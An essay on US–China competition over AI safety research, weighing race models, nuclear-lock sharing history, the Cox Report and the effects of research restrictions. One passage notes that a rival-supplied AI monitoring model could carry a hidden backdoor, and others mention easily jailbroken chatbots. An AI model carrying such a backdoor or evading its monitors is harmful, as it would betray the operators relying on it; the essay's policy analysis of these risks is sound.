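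Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) do include such learning in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*. They ask why AI might be just as risky some years after a safety breakthrough that everyone has heard about. In their model, a company that accepts more risk can build a more capable system. The breakthrough makes any given system safer, but it also tempts a company that wants to beat its competitors to build a more powerful one. Modeling Cooperation, which built the app, explains in *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* that competition can cancel the whole benefit.

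The outcome depends on how careful the companies were before. A company that ignores safety is already building the most powerful system it can, so it can't go much further after a safety breakthrough, and risk falls. A more careful company can speed up, so a small safety improvement may not improve total safety, though a large enough one still does. Total risk can also rise in the model, but Modeling Cooperation calls this "highly unlikely to apply in practice" because it requires two restrictive assumptions.

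On this model, a new safety method would most reliably reduce a rival's accidents if that rival is reckless. This is a problem for people who want to withhold safety research from China because they think it is reckless. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft about two competing states, reaches a similar conclusion about hostility. Small safety gains can backfire in its model too, but when the two states are more hostile, it takes a smaller gain to start reducing the danger.

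In a newer model, from Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), two companies compete, and each one's profits grow as its own technology advances and shrink as its rival's does. Whichever company is ahead also raises the chance of a disaster that ends both companies' profits. If each can see at once when the other stops, both stop by the time the percentage gain in profit from further progress no longer exceeds the risk of disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that the model may apply to the United States and China.

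The model does not include safety research, but we can use the rule to work out the effect of a lower risk. Suppose that progress adds 12 percent a year to profits at first, and that this gain falls by one percentage point a year, whatever the rival's technology. After t years the gain is 12 − t percent. If the yearly risk of disaster is t percent by then, the companies stop after six years, when both are 6 percent. The table shows what happens as safety research repeatedly halves the risk. All the numbers are invented.

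| Yearly risk of disaster after t years | When the companies stop | Total chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2t percent | 4 years | 15% |
| t percent | 6 years | 16% |
| t/2 percent | 8 years | 15% |
| t/4 percent | 9.6 years | 11% |

The first halving of the yearly risk slightly raises the total risk, because the companies continue for two more years into more dangerous territory. The second only reverses that increase, and the third clearly lowers the total. So in a race between cautious competitors, a modest safety advance may be useless or mildly harmful, while a big one is worth having. Even in the last row, though, cutting the yearly risk to an eighth of its original level reduces the total by only about a quarter.

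Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy can lead to disaster, because both companies may keep going if one would learn too late that the other had stopped. Armstrong and colleagues found that information made things worse, but in their model teams learn how skilled their rivals are, whereas these companies learn whether their rivals have stopped. Governments might therefore do well to share evidence of restraint even if they keep their progress secret.

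All this assumes that competitors weigh the risks. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which the advantage of coming first is so large that the players go ahead no matter how bad the possible disaster is. A safety method would do little to make such players less cautious, because they would go ahead without it.

An experiment with people also provides some evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race. Their choices depended on who was ahead and how the two sides had played so far. Once the researchers took these into account, a participant's general attitude to risk did not significantly predict unsafe choices. If governments behave similarly, which is very uncertain, a country that restricts its rival to stay ahead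 could make that rival less careful. The pattern came from exploratory analysis, so researchers should test it again before governments base policy on it.

### What withholding can achieve

Much of this knowledge is already public, including the American models and data used in Safe RLHF, and no export rule can make it secret again. The American government can still restrict unpublished methods, security know-how and the tacit skill of experienced staff.

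China's researchers would probably discover many of the unpublished methods themselves. RAND accepts this but replies that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. That is a fair argument for withholding a method that makes models much more capable. It is weaker for a method that mainly makes them refuse harmful requests, because the rival's less secure models will be in use around the world during those months.

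A rival may also build powerful AI without the safety knowledge withheld from it. *America First Meets Safety First*, an opinion piece in AI Frontiers, argues that American controls on chips and chip-making equipment have only delayed China's development of very powerful AI. If hardware controls can't prevent it, withholding alignment methods is unlikely to.

Chinese companies' behaviour gives some support to this view. DeepSeek released its models in 2025 despite their weak safeguards, so better safeguards would have made little difference to its willingness to release them. Z.ai did delay releasing GLM-5.3, and might not have done so with better safeguards. But the delay was short, so even a method that eliminated it would have sped up the company's work very little.

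Chip controls also limit risk compensation. In the illustration above, a country that doubles its safety knowledge has to more than double its pace before its risk rises. A Chinese company that is already using every chip it can get will struggle to do that, however safe it feels. An American official could therefore consistently support both strict chip controls and open alignment research. However, some safety research also makes models more efficient, which weakens this argument because a company can then do more with the same chips.

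Instead of sharing safety research with a rival, a state could help only its own careful developers. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that subsidies for safety-conscious developers do not reliably make a race safer when their competitors are almost as careful.

A leader could also ask for something in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), another preliminary draft, models a deal like the one in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the leader shares some discoveries and its rival agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology. A single payment would not work because the rival could take the money and keep racing. Regular payments would not work either, because the leader would stop paying once it was too far ahead to catch. Shared knowledge keeps the rival close enough to rejoin the race if the leader breaks the deal. When the prize for winning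 is large, the deal works only if the gap between the two countries is neither too big nor too small.

These replies are less convincing for military use. A company may release a chatbot that is easy to jailbreak, but a general has more reason to keep an unreliable system away from missiles. A safety method could do real harm if it made the system reliable enough to use but not reliable enough to trust in a crisis. Outsiders can't easily judge how cautious armies are now, because armies seldom publish why they reject a system.

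## What happened when nuclear rivals shared safety technology?

Governments faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons. Since the 1960s the United States has helped rivals prevent accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosions, though it has also refused several requests for help.

### Locks for nuclear weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that stops people from setting off a nuclear weapon without authority. By about 1960 the United States had stationed many nuclear weapons with its NATO allies in Europe, some of them very lightly guarded. On one runway, American inspectors found an allied aircraft loaded with working nuclear bombs, with a foreign pilot in the cockpit and a single 18-year-old American sentry on guard. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if he tried to take off without orders, but Harold Agnew, a physicist on the inspection team, told him to shoot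 the bomb instead.

In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for all the nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, set out four possible aims for the locks in a memo attached to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). A lock could stop a deranged individual from using a weapon, meet the legal requirement for American control, stop troops from using a weapon without orders in a crisis, or make a weapon useless to anyone who seized it. Wiesner thought the available locks would do a good deal to prevent unauthorised use by individuals and troops. But they could not fully protect a stolen weapon unless it also destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock. He expected the programme to cost about $23 million and take until August 1964.

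The first locks were either mechanical combination locks over the socket for an arming plug or electrical switches that needed a four-digit code. Four digits allow 10,000 codes, so a thief could try them all in 28 hours at one every ten seconds. Later locks used up to 12 digits and disabled the weapon after too many wrong guesses. Engineers also buried them deep inside the weapon so that nobody could simply wire around them. An engineer would therefore have to explain part of the weapon to explain one of these later locks fully.

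An engineer can explain some protections against accidents without describing a warhead. For example, American designers isolate a weapon's firing circuit behind two switches. One closes only when it receives the operator's coded signal, and the other only when it senses the right flight path. If each has less than a one in 1,000 chance of closing by accident, and the two fail independently, the chance that both close is less than one in a million. It is much harder to explain how to achieve one-point safety without describing the warhead, because it depends on the design of the conventional explosive and the nuclear core. One-point safety means that the weapon produces almost no nuclear explosion if its conventional explosive goes off at a single point.

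### What Washington told Moscow

The United States shared basic PAL designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. Bucknall and colleagues say this was possible because both countries saw the benefit of preventing an accidental escalation and the early locks were simple enough to explain without exposing weapons secrets. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, shared some of this information publicly in a speech at an arms-control conference in Michigan. The government kept the engineering details secret, especially the protections against bypassing a lock, and most of those details are still classified.

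The Soviet Union later developed a similar system. It is unclear how much American help contributed, since Soviet leaders had their own reasons to want control over their generals. The locks proved useful when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991 and left the world's third-largest nuclear stockpile in Ukraine, because Moscow controlled the codes. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the weapons.

Even the American military was slow to adopt its own invention. In 1974 the defence secretary discovered that many of the smaller battlefield weapons still had no PALs. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the air force had set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until 1977, so that a missing code could never delay a launch. The air force has disputed his account.

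### Simple devices and complex ones

A state often has an interest in making its rival's weapons safer. In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding draws on this history to argue that a state's ability to do so depends partly on the technology. If a device is simple, the rival's engineers can build their own version from a description. A complex device also requires tacit knowledge, so experts from the two countries have to work together closely. That brings people who know weapons secrets into regular contact with foreigners who would like to learn them, a risk governments are unlikely to accept unless the two groups of experts already trust each other. Ding compares the Soviet case with later American dealings with Russia, China and Pakistan.

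China asked for help with PALs at least twice. In 1982 Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, became the first Westerner known to visit China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recounts that Agnew brought a Chinese request for PAL technology back to Washington. The Energy Department, which runs the American weapons laboratories, refused, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbade such help. Agnew thought the refusal short-sighted, and its legal basis was doubtful, because the treaty's ban on assistance is meant to prevent new nuclear powers and the treaty counts China as an existing one.

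When China asked again for help with PALs in the early 1990s, the Clinton administration feared that answering would reveal too much about American weapon designs. By 1994, scientists at Los Alamos suspected that Russia had helped China instead.

The treaty was a bigger obstacle with Pakistan because it does not recognise Pakistan as a nuclear power. After the attacks of September 2001, American officials worried that terrorists might seize a Pakistani weapon, but decided that they could not legally share PALs. According to RAND, they also feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it had better control over their launch, increasing the overall risk. Outside experts believed that Pakistan stored its warheads in pieces, apart from its missiles. A country that does this has little need for locks, and receiving them might encourage it to assemble its weapons.

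This fear was realistic, because PALs had already had a similar effect on the American military. Commanders resisted PALs until they saw that locked weapons could be spread more widely across Europe in a crisis. Spreading the weapons out made them harder for the Soviet Union to destroy in a surprise attack, but it also put more of them at risk of capture.

Pakistani officials suspected that an American lock would contain a hidden switch that Washington could use to disable their weapons. The United States instead spent about $100 million on helicopters, night-vision equipment, nuclear detectors and training for Pakistan, and Pakistan reportedly developed its own locks.

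American scientists gave France, an ally, more help than a bare description but stopped short of close cooperation. In the early 1970s French scientists described their own work on PALs, and the Americans told them when they were on the wrong track. This "negative guidance" revealed much less than a blueprint would have, but it works only if the recipient is already skilled and willing to describe its own designs.

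### American scientists in China's weapons laboratories

The United States and China did work together on less sensitive subjects than PALs. Most of what is publicly known about the meetings between their weapons scientists comes from Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997. He pressed for the exchanges, so he knows them well but is not neutral.

Yang Fujia, a Shanghai physicist, arranged many of the early visits. In 1988 he brought five scientists from China's weapons programme to Los Alamos, including Yu Min, known as the father of the Chinese hydrogen bomb. Two years later five Americans toured Lop Nur and several Chinese weapons sites. The Chinese let them in knowing that only two were weapons scientists and the other three worked in intelligence analysis.

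In February 1994 Yang brought another group to the three American weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. It included Hu Side, who soon became head of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. That October Hecker and four colleagues visited the academy's headquarters in Mianyang, in south-western China. Hecker had concluded from earlier contacts that China relied on careful handling to prevent accidents with its warheads, and that their designs apparently lacked one-point safety. The Chinese scientists wanted to work together on warhead safety as well as on lasers, shock waves and computing. They were fairly open with their guests, but Hecker learned only later that the academy had carried out a nuclear test at Lop Nur that same week.

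An official programme was under way by then. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) traces it to a July 1994 request from Robert Einhorn of the State Department. Hecker adds that Einhorn was approving a plan that had grown out of more than a decade of contacts.

The American government limited the programme to the protection of nuclear material, ways to verify and monitor arms agreements, export controls, and energy and the environment. It left warhead safety for later, if the two sides came to trust each other enough. Officials from six parts of the government supervised the work. Both countries also brought in civilian laboratories, and the Los Alamos scientists lost much of their direct contact with the academy.

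Sharing mainly improved how nuclear material was guarded and accounted for. As in a shop's stocktaking, staff add deliveries to the opening stock, subtract what has left, and compare the result with what they can measure. If a plant starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships 30, it should have 90 left. If the staff measure 89, a kilogram may be missing, or their instruments may be wrong. Better instruments help staff tell theft from error without making a bomb more powerful.

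The two sides held their first joint workshops in 1996 and began joint projects in 1997. In June 1998 they spent a week at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian laboratory in Beijing, showing Chinese officials how to combine such instruments with locks, alarms and guards. American scientists hoped to move on to harder subjects.

### The Cox Report

In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican, to investigate whether two American satellite companies had given China missile know-how. That October the committee extended its inquiry to the weapons laboratories. In 1995 a Chinese informant had given the CIA evidence that China had detailed information about the W88, a compact American warhead for submarine missiles, and some about six other warheads.

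The Cox Report, which the committee completed in January 1999, concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American nuclear weapons and could use it in its next generation of missiles. It also described the laboratory exchanges as poorly controlled. In March the *New York Times* reported a breach at Los Alamos, and two days later the government announced that it had fired Wen Ho Lee, a scientist there. Prosecutors charged Lee with copying restricted files to an insecure computer, but not with spying. He spent months in solitary confinement before pleading guilty to one count, and the judge apologised to him. Hecker nonetheless considers Lee's security violations serious.

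Scientists disputed much of the Cox Report. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* argues that the exchanges were under elaborate controls from the start, and calls their suspension a setback for arms control. A group at Stanford University found factual errors in the report and complained that readers could not tell how much China had learned from spying and how much from open sources.

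A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah found that China had obtained classified weapons information by espionage and had probably saved time by doing so. It also found that China was more likely to have used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel recommended assessing the scientific contacts separately, and noted that they might help with safety and non-proliferation.

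The official programme can't have been the source of the W88 information, because the informant came forward in 1995, before the first workshop. Earlier contacts are harder to rule out. Hecker writes that nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos, but another physicist, Peter Lee, pleaded guilty in 1997 to passing secrets to Chinese scientists. He had told them about classified laser research during a visit to Beijing in 1985, when he worked at Los Alamos. Ding's argument would lead us to expect this kind of leak when weapons scientists meet.

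Hecker's own account also supports a better argument for restriction than the one about stolen documents. He thinks the Chinese visitors mainly wanted to learn how American laboratories trained people and organised research. China later rebuilt its weapons academy along similar lines, with its own graduate school, large experimental facilities and powerful computers. Hecker offers this as evidence that China did not succeed simply by stealing. But if he is right, China learned something of military value from lawful visits. How much it learned from them is uncertain, because the United States had described its approach openly and China did most of the rebuilding after the exchanges had ended.

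China's government broke off contact with the American laboratories after the Cox Report. In the early 2000s both sides tried to restore it. General Qian Shaojun, who was in charge of Chinese weapons research, asked for a letter from the Energy Department stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both countries. The American official responsible, Linton Brooks, could get agreement on "legal" but not on "beneficial". Qian insisted on both, partly because the report had humiliated China's weapons scientists, whose friends and relatives now thought the scientists had stolen their best ideas.

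Civilian cooperation recovered. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the two countries improved security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material. In 2016 they opened a nuclear security training centre outside Beijing. American scientists believe that some of this know-how reached the weapons academy through Chinese civilian colleagues, but they lost the access they would need to confirm it.

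Universities and private groups took over part of the exchange. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes Stanford's work with Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 to 2020, which included protection against nuclear terrorism. Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) reports that the physicist Hui Zhang called for the laboratory exchanges to resume, starting with less sensitive subjects, but they never did. NTI (2026), an American group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, reports that rivalry has since derailed official cooperation on nuclear security too. In July 2026, NTI helped hold an unofficial meeting at the training centre.

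### Why Russia was different

American scientists got much further with Russia. In 1988, American and Soviet experts had measured each other's underground nuclear tests to see whether they could verify a treaty, so many of them already knew one another when the directors of the weapons laboratories exchanged visits in 1992. The scientists first worked together on basic science, then on protecting nuclear material. In 1994, their governments agreed to exchange unclassified information about the safety and security of warheads.

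Russia also needed help urgently. Its laboratories could barely pay their staff, and Washington feared that somebody would sell plutonium or expertise. The United States and Russia had less to lose by talking, because each already knew how to build advanced weapons. The United States had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715, compared with about 45 for China. Chinese scientists had more to learn from an exchange, which gave American officials more reason to worry.

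The cooperation with Russia lasted about twenty years and then broke down as relations worsened. In late 2014 Russia told the United States that it would end most of the joint work on securing Russian nuclear material.

China had meanwhile begun working with Russia. In 1993 Russian weapons scientists went to Mianyang to calibrate sensors for high-pressure experiments, which are useful in weapons research. The cooperation was still going on in 2020, according to a letter from the academy's president. Hecker found that it dealt mainly with science relevant to weapons, and much less with the safety and security subjects that Americans had tried to pursue with China before their own cooperation ended.

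### Do the cases support Ding?

| Country and period | Technology | Earlier contact between experts | What the United States did | Other possible reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1960s | Simple locks | Limited | Described them | Fear of war after the Cuban missile crisis |
| Russia, from 1992 | Protection of material, warhead safety | Joint test measurements in 1988 | Cooperated for about 20 years | Russia's economic collapse; similar knowledge on both sides |
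| China, 1980s and 1990s | Locks, protection of material | Scientific visits from 1978 | Refused to share locks; cooperated on material until 1999 | Fear of espionage; party politics |
| Pakistan, from 2001 | Locks | Little | Refused, but gave other equipment | The treaty; fear of higher readiness |

The Soviet and Russian cases fit Ding's argument well. So does the Clinton administration's refusal to help China, since the administration said it worried that a modern lock would reveal too much about the weapon. The earlier refusal fits less well, because McNaughton had described simple locks in public twenty years before, and the Energy Department could at least have repeated what he said. Either the Chinese wanted something more advanced, or Washington simply did not want to help.

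The Chinese exchanges also show that trust between scientists is not enough to keep cooperation going. Hecker and Hu Side got on well and both wanted to continue, but politicians and generals stopped them. Pakistan is the weakest evidence for Ding's argument, because the legal problem and the fear of higher readiness would have discouraged sharing however simple the device was. Four countries with so many differences between them are too few to separate the effect of the technology from the effect of politics.

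### How far the comparison applies to AI

The biggest difference is that a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful, whereas some AI safety methods, such as RLHF, also make models more capable. A closer equivalent to a PAL would be a rule that two people must approve any copying of a model's weights. An American company could explain that rule to a Chinese one in a sentence without making the Chinese company's models more capable.

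Ding's distinction between simple and complex technology is still useful for AI, but the line is in a different place. The self-reminder defence for ChatGPT is simple enough to share in a paragraph. RLHF is complex, but once Huang and colleagues had reproduced it, they could publish the code and details. Weapons scientists could never have published the details of a warhead, so they needed private meetings to pass on complex knowledge. AI researchers need such meetings less often, mainly for things companies keep secret, such as how they defend their servers.

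The organisations involved also differ. A few state laboratories held almost all the relevant nuclear knowledge, so a single letter could open an exchange between them and one general could block it. AI safety researchers work at hundreds of companies and universities, so no official can supervise all their contacts, and a scandal like the one in 1999 would probably not end them all. But AI safety methods are harder to put into use everywhere. A government that learned about PALs could order its own forces to install them. To get a safety method into every Chinese or American chatbot, a government would have to persuade or compel many companies, some of which would lose customers if their models refused more requests.

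RAND concludes that earlier contact between experts helped the United States cooperate with Moscow, and that the lack of it made cooperation with China and Pakistan harder even when there was a good case for sharing. American AI experts might therefore benefit from getting to know their Chinese counterparts before an emergency, even if they only discuss general matters at first. The Chinese case is poor evidence for this lesson, since the two countries' weapons scientists had been visiting each other for years. But the Russian case supports it, because people who had worked together in 1988 could act quickly when the Soviet Union fell apart.

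Pakistan's fear of a hidden switch applies to AI as well. A country that learns how a lock works can build its own and know what is in it, but it has to trust a finished lock from a rival. Similarly, a Chinese developer has little reason to fear sabotage when it uses a published American training method on its own model. It would have much more reason to worry about installing an American model to monitor its systems, because the weights could contain a backdoor.

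## What happens to research when the channels are restricted?

American and Chinese scientists with partners in the other country produced less influential work after Washington began to police such ties in 2018. Their work received roughly 6 to 10 percent fewer citations, according to the best studies. None of these studies measures AI safety research, so we have to judge how much of the result applies to it.

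In August of that year, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, asked universities to look for grant-holders with undeclared foreign money or posts. In November the Justice Department launched the China Initiative to stop Chinese economic espionage. Many of its cases were against academics who had not disclosed Chinese jobs or income. The department ended the programme in early 2022.

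### Scientists who left

*Caught in the crossfire* (2023), by Yu Xie and colleagues, tracked scientists with Chinese surnames who first published from an American institution and later listed a foreign one. *Reverse Brain Drain*, a summary from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre, reports that 900 of them left in 2010 and 2,621 in 2021, and that departures rose by 75 percent after the China Initiative began. The share going to mainland China or Hong Kong grew from 48 to 67 percent, so the number going there roughly quadrupled, from about 430 to about 1,760, while the number going elsewhere nearly doubled.

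These figures count departures over time without a comparison group, such as Indian scientists in the United States, so they can't show how many people left because of the Initiative. As a rough estimate, if the 75 percent increase is from 2018 to 2021, about 1,500 scientists left in 2018, and departures had been growing by 6 to 7 percent a year. At that pace, about 1,800 would have left in 2021. The other 800 or so may have left because of the Initiative, the pandemic or better jobs in China. Two smaller problems are that the method counts American-born scientists with Chinese surnames and misses anyone who stopped publishing after leaving.

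Xie's team also surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent in the United States between December 2021 and March 2022. Seventy-two percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 percent had considered leaving. Among those with federal grants, 45 percent wanted to avoid applying for more, mostly because they feared legal trouble if they made a mistake on a form. People with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, and not everyone who considers leaving does. Almost as many respondents attributed their fear to anti-Asian violence as to investigations. The survey is relevant to AI because engineers and computer scientists were more likely than others to be afraid and to avoid federal grants.

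### What the collaborators lost

*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) tracked the papers of 35,140 senior life scientists in the United States who had published with someone at a Chinese institution between 2010 and 2014. The comparison group was 78,086 others who had foreign co-authors but none in China. The study covered both groups' papers from 2015 to 2021.

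Citations fell in both groups because newer papers have had less time to collect them. For scientists with Chinese partners, average citations to a year's papers fell from 384 before 2019 to 147 afterwards, or 38 percent of the earlier figure. In the comparison group, the average fell from 114 to 48, or 42 percent. The scientists with Chinese partners therefore received about 9 percent fewer citations than they would have if theirs had fallen at the comparison group's rate. After Jia and colleagues adjusted for differences between the groups, the shortfall was about 10 percent. The number of papers barely changed.

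The two groups followed similar trends until 2018, and the gap opened in 2019, before the pandemic. China's long border closure may have widened it later. Jia and colleagues found that the loss was larger in fields that depended more on NIH money and on Chinese partners, which suggests the pandemic was not the main cause. But they can't tell whether the papers got worse or other scientists became less willing to cite them.

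Most of the damage was probably to the work of scientists who were never investigated. By July 2021, the disclosed NIH cases involved at least 214 scientists, who would make up only 0.6 percent of the group with Chinese partners even if all of them belonged to it. Scientists at universities with publicly reported cases also did no worse than scientists elsewhere. Several of the 12 researchers interviewed said they had dropped or avoided Chinese projects because a reporting mistake could bring an investigation, and had lost access to students, laboratories and machines as a result. Collaboration with other countries did not make up for the loss. The NIH's director, Monica Bertagnolli, later acknowledged that government actions had created a difficult climate for Asian colleagues, according to *Pandora's Box*, a journal editorial.

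Chinese scientists suffered a similar loss. *Scientific Isolation* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) compared 23,662 researchers in China who had relied heavily on American co-authors with 17,858 who had relied heavily on European ones. After 2018, the first group's citations fell by 6 percent relative to the second group's, and its papers in leading journals fell by about 9 percent. The first group found new co-authors as often as before, but the replacements had weaker publication records. The loss was greatest for the most productive researchers and in fields that Americans dominated.

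Aghion and colleagues estimate that researchers in China would have published about 72,000 papers in top journals in 2021 without the restrictions, instead of 60,000. That is a loss of a sixth, though China's total output fell by only 4 percent. Both national figures are rough, because they extend the pattern in the sample to all Chinese researchers. The measured loss may also be too big, because American pressure could have made Europeans more attractive as partners, which would have helped the European comparison group. Aghion and colleagues also mention a study by Li and Wang with a similar design, which found a considerably smaller effect.

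The loss per affected researcher was about the same on both sides, but 146,000 Chinese researchers had American partners in 2018, while 99,000 American researchers had Chinese ones. Somebody who wants to slow China down could see this as a success, though China's output of top papers kept growing.

### Suspicion without a rule

Scientists can also restrict collaboration themselves when they review each other's proposals. SCCEI's *The China Penalty Is Quietly Reshaping American Science* describes a 2026 experiment in which 7,154 scientists in the United States read a proposal for a National Science Foundation grant. The proposal was unclassified and had passed peer review. Only the foreign partner's location varied, between Germany and China. Forty-eight percent of the scientists would fund the proposal unconditionally with a German partner, compared with 30 percent with a Chinese partner.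 Among 1,249 officials and foreign-policy experts, the figures were 68 and 28 percent.

Only 4.5 percent of the scientists and 12.6 percent of the policy group rejected the Chinese project outright. Most of the scientists wanted conditions, above all that the partner have no military ties. SCCEI calls the gap a bias, but part of it may be a sensible response, since many Chinese universities do work for the army. However, the gap was about as large for environmental science as for robotics, which is harder to defend on security grounds. Only about 3 percent of the scientists in the original sample took part. Random assignment makes the comparison between the two versions sound for those who answered, but the other 97 percent may think differently.

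### What may carry over to AI safety

AI safety researchers need access to each other's laboratories less than biologists do, because they can share code and models online. Companies or private donors fund many of them, so a threat to federal grants matters less to them. Researchers in rival states also write few safety papers together, so restrictions would put little joint work at risk.

On the other hand, good partners are harder to replace in a small field. Aghion and colleagues found the largest losses in fields where Americans dominated, and American institutions lead AI safety research by most measures. A Chinese team that loses an American partner experienced in testing models for dangerous abilities may not find anyone as good at home. Fear of investigation probably carries over to AI safety most directly, since it depends on a researcher's background and contacts and very little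 on equipment.

Joint AI research between the United States and China has held up fairly well so far. *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, by the Australian security think tank ASPI, finds that collaboration on critical technologies peaked in 2019, but the United States is still China's largest research partner. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) cites a finding by the research company alphaXiv that American and Chinese researchers had worked together on AI more often since 2018 than researchers from any other two countries.

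### Where Chinese AI researchers work now

Restrictions can also change where researchers build their careers. Sheehan and Zhuang's study for the Carnegie Endowment found that most leading Chinese researchers in America had stayed. The study used data from the Global AI Talent Tracker, for which the think tank MacroPolo counted researchers with papers at the NeurIPS conference. MacroPolo later repeated the count.

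| Share of top AI researchers who | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| took their first degree in China | 29% | 47% |
| took their first degree in the United States | 20% | 18% |
| worked in China | 11% | 28% |
| worked in the United States | 59% | 42% |

Both results can be true because the people already in America mostly stayed, while a growing number of younger researchers never went. According to the data firm Digital Science, China now has more active AI researchers than the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe combined, and 47 percent of them are students, compared with about 30 percent in the West. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution looked at the careers of DeepSeek's researchers and found that more than half had never left China to study or work, so an American visa rule could not have kept their skills from the company.

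Some senior researchers have returned to China. Wu Yonghui left Google DeepMind in early 2025 to lead AI research at ByteDance. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that Yao Shunyu, known for his work on AI agents, moved from OpenAI to Tencent. Chinese companies including Ant Group and Kuaishou had recruiting booths at NeurIPS. A doctoral student in Texas told KrASIA that about 30 percent of the AI researchers around him return to China. That is one person's impression, but it would be consistent with younger researchers being more willing to leave than the established ones in the Carnegie sample.

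It is hard to say how many of them American policy drove away. Sheehan told KrASIA that China offered few chances to do leading AI research five or ten years ago, but lots by 2025. A researcher with a good offer in Beijing may leave California even if nobody there treated him with suspicion. Microsoft's relocation offers suggest that many engineers would also rather stay in China for family reasons.

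### What the courts found

Restrictions might be worth their drawbacks if they prevented enough theft. Chinese theft of American technology is well documented, but court records contain few cases of theft through open research.

| Defendant | What the case was about | Outcome | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, Google engineer | Copied thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and data centres while starting a company in China | Convicted of economic espionage and trade-secret theft, January 2026 | His employer's internal files |
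| Xu Yanjun, Chinese intelligence officer | Tried to get jet-engine secrets from GE Aviation | 20 years in prison, 2022 | A GE engineer, whom he reached through an invitation to lecture at a Chinese university |
| Yu Zhou and Li Chen, researchers at an Ohio children's hospital | Stole methods for isolating exosomes, tiny particles that cells release | Pleaded guilty, 2020; 33 and 30 months in prison | Unpublished work in their own laboratories |
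| Song Guo Zheng, Ohio State University | Hid his Chinese posts while using about $4 million in NIH grants | Pleaded guilty, 2020; 37 months in prison | Federally funded research |
| Charles Lieber, Harvard University | Lied about his paid role at a university in Wuhan | Convicted, 2021; six months' home confinement | Prosecutors did not charge him with passing secrets |
| Anming Hu, University of Tennessee | Prosecutors said he hid a Chinese post from NASA | Acquitted, 2021 | None shown |

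A ban on joint papers would not have stopped Ding or the two hospital researchers, who took material that their employers had never published, though better security might have. Xu's case better supports restriction, because he used an academic invitation to meet his target, but the material he wanted was in GE's files. In Zheng's case, the route was federally funded research itself. Prosecutors said he had used NIH money to build up China's expertise in immunology, and stricter disclosure rules were a reasonable response.

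Hidden military ties have been harder to prosecute. In July 2020 the FBI arrested Zhao Kaikai, who was studying machine learning at Indiana University, and accused him of hiding his service at the National University of Defense Technology. A year later prosecutors dropped the charges against him and four other Chinese researchers accused of similar lies. By then, FBI analysts had questioned whether the visa form's question about military service was clear enough. The dropped charges don't show that the ties were harmless, since a person can do military research without committing visa fraud.

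Physics World's *Survey finds a third of Chinese scientists in the US feel unwelcome* counts more than 20 cases that the Justice Department brought against scientists of Chinese descent under the China Initiative, and says most ended in acquittals or hung juries. That overstates the acquittals, because some defendants pleaded guilty and prosecutors dropped other cases before trial. But few of the Initiative's cases concerned spying. In late 2021, MIT Technology Review found charges under the Economic Espionage Act in 19 of the 77 cases it could identify. Thorp (2022), in *The China Initiative must end*, goes further, saying that investigators found very little evidence, if any, that trade secrets had reached China prematurely. Thorp edits *Science*, and the claim, made in an opinion piece, fits the academic cases better than the company ones.

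Court records can't show how many people the prosecutions deterred, and they leave out undetected thefts and lawful transfers. If an American professor trains a Chinese student who later works on missiles, nobody has committed a crime, though the training may matter more than a stolen file. Prosecution can also make lawful transfers more likely. Lieber, whose research the Pentagon and the NIH had funded, joined Tsinghua's graduate school in Shenzhen full time in 2025.

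### How people weigh the costs

In November 2026, Brookings' *Does scientific collaboration with China make America stronger or more vulnerable?* brought together experts who disagreed about whether the United States should be more open or more closed to Chinese science. ASPI takes the fall in joint work on critical technologies as a sign that policies against Chinese exploitation of foreign research are having an effect. The policies probably are reducing collaboration, but a fall in joint papers doesn't show that China lost anything its military needed.

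Simon (2026), in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, argues that a more closed United States would have to pay for what openness used to supply, including graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, and sees little sign of it doing so on a large scale. Chinese students earned about 5,800 of the 34,000 American doctorates in science and engineering in 2020, and between 2005 and 2015 some 87 percent of such graduates planned to stay. Simon's argument is about total scientific strength, so someone could accept it and still want to keep military universities out of a few sensitive projects.

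### When export rules get in the way of safety tests

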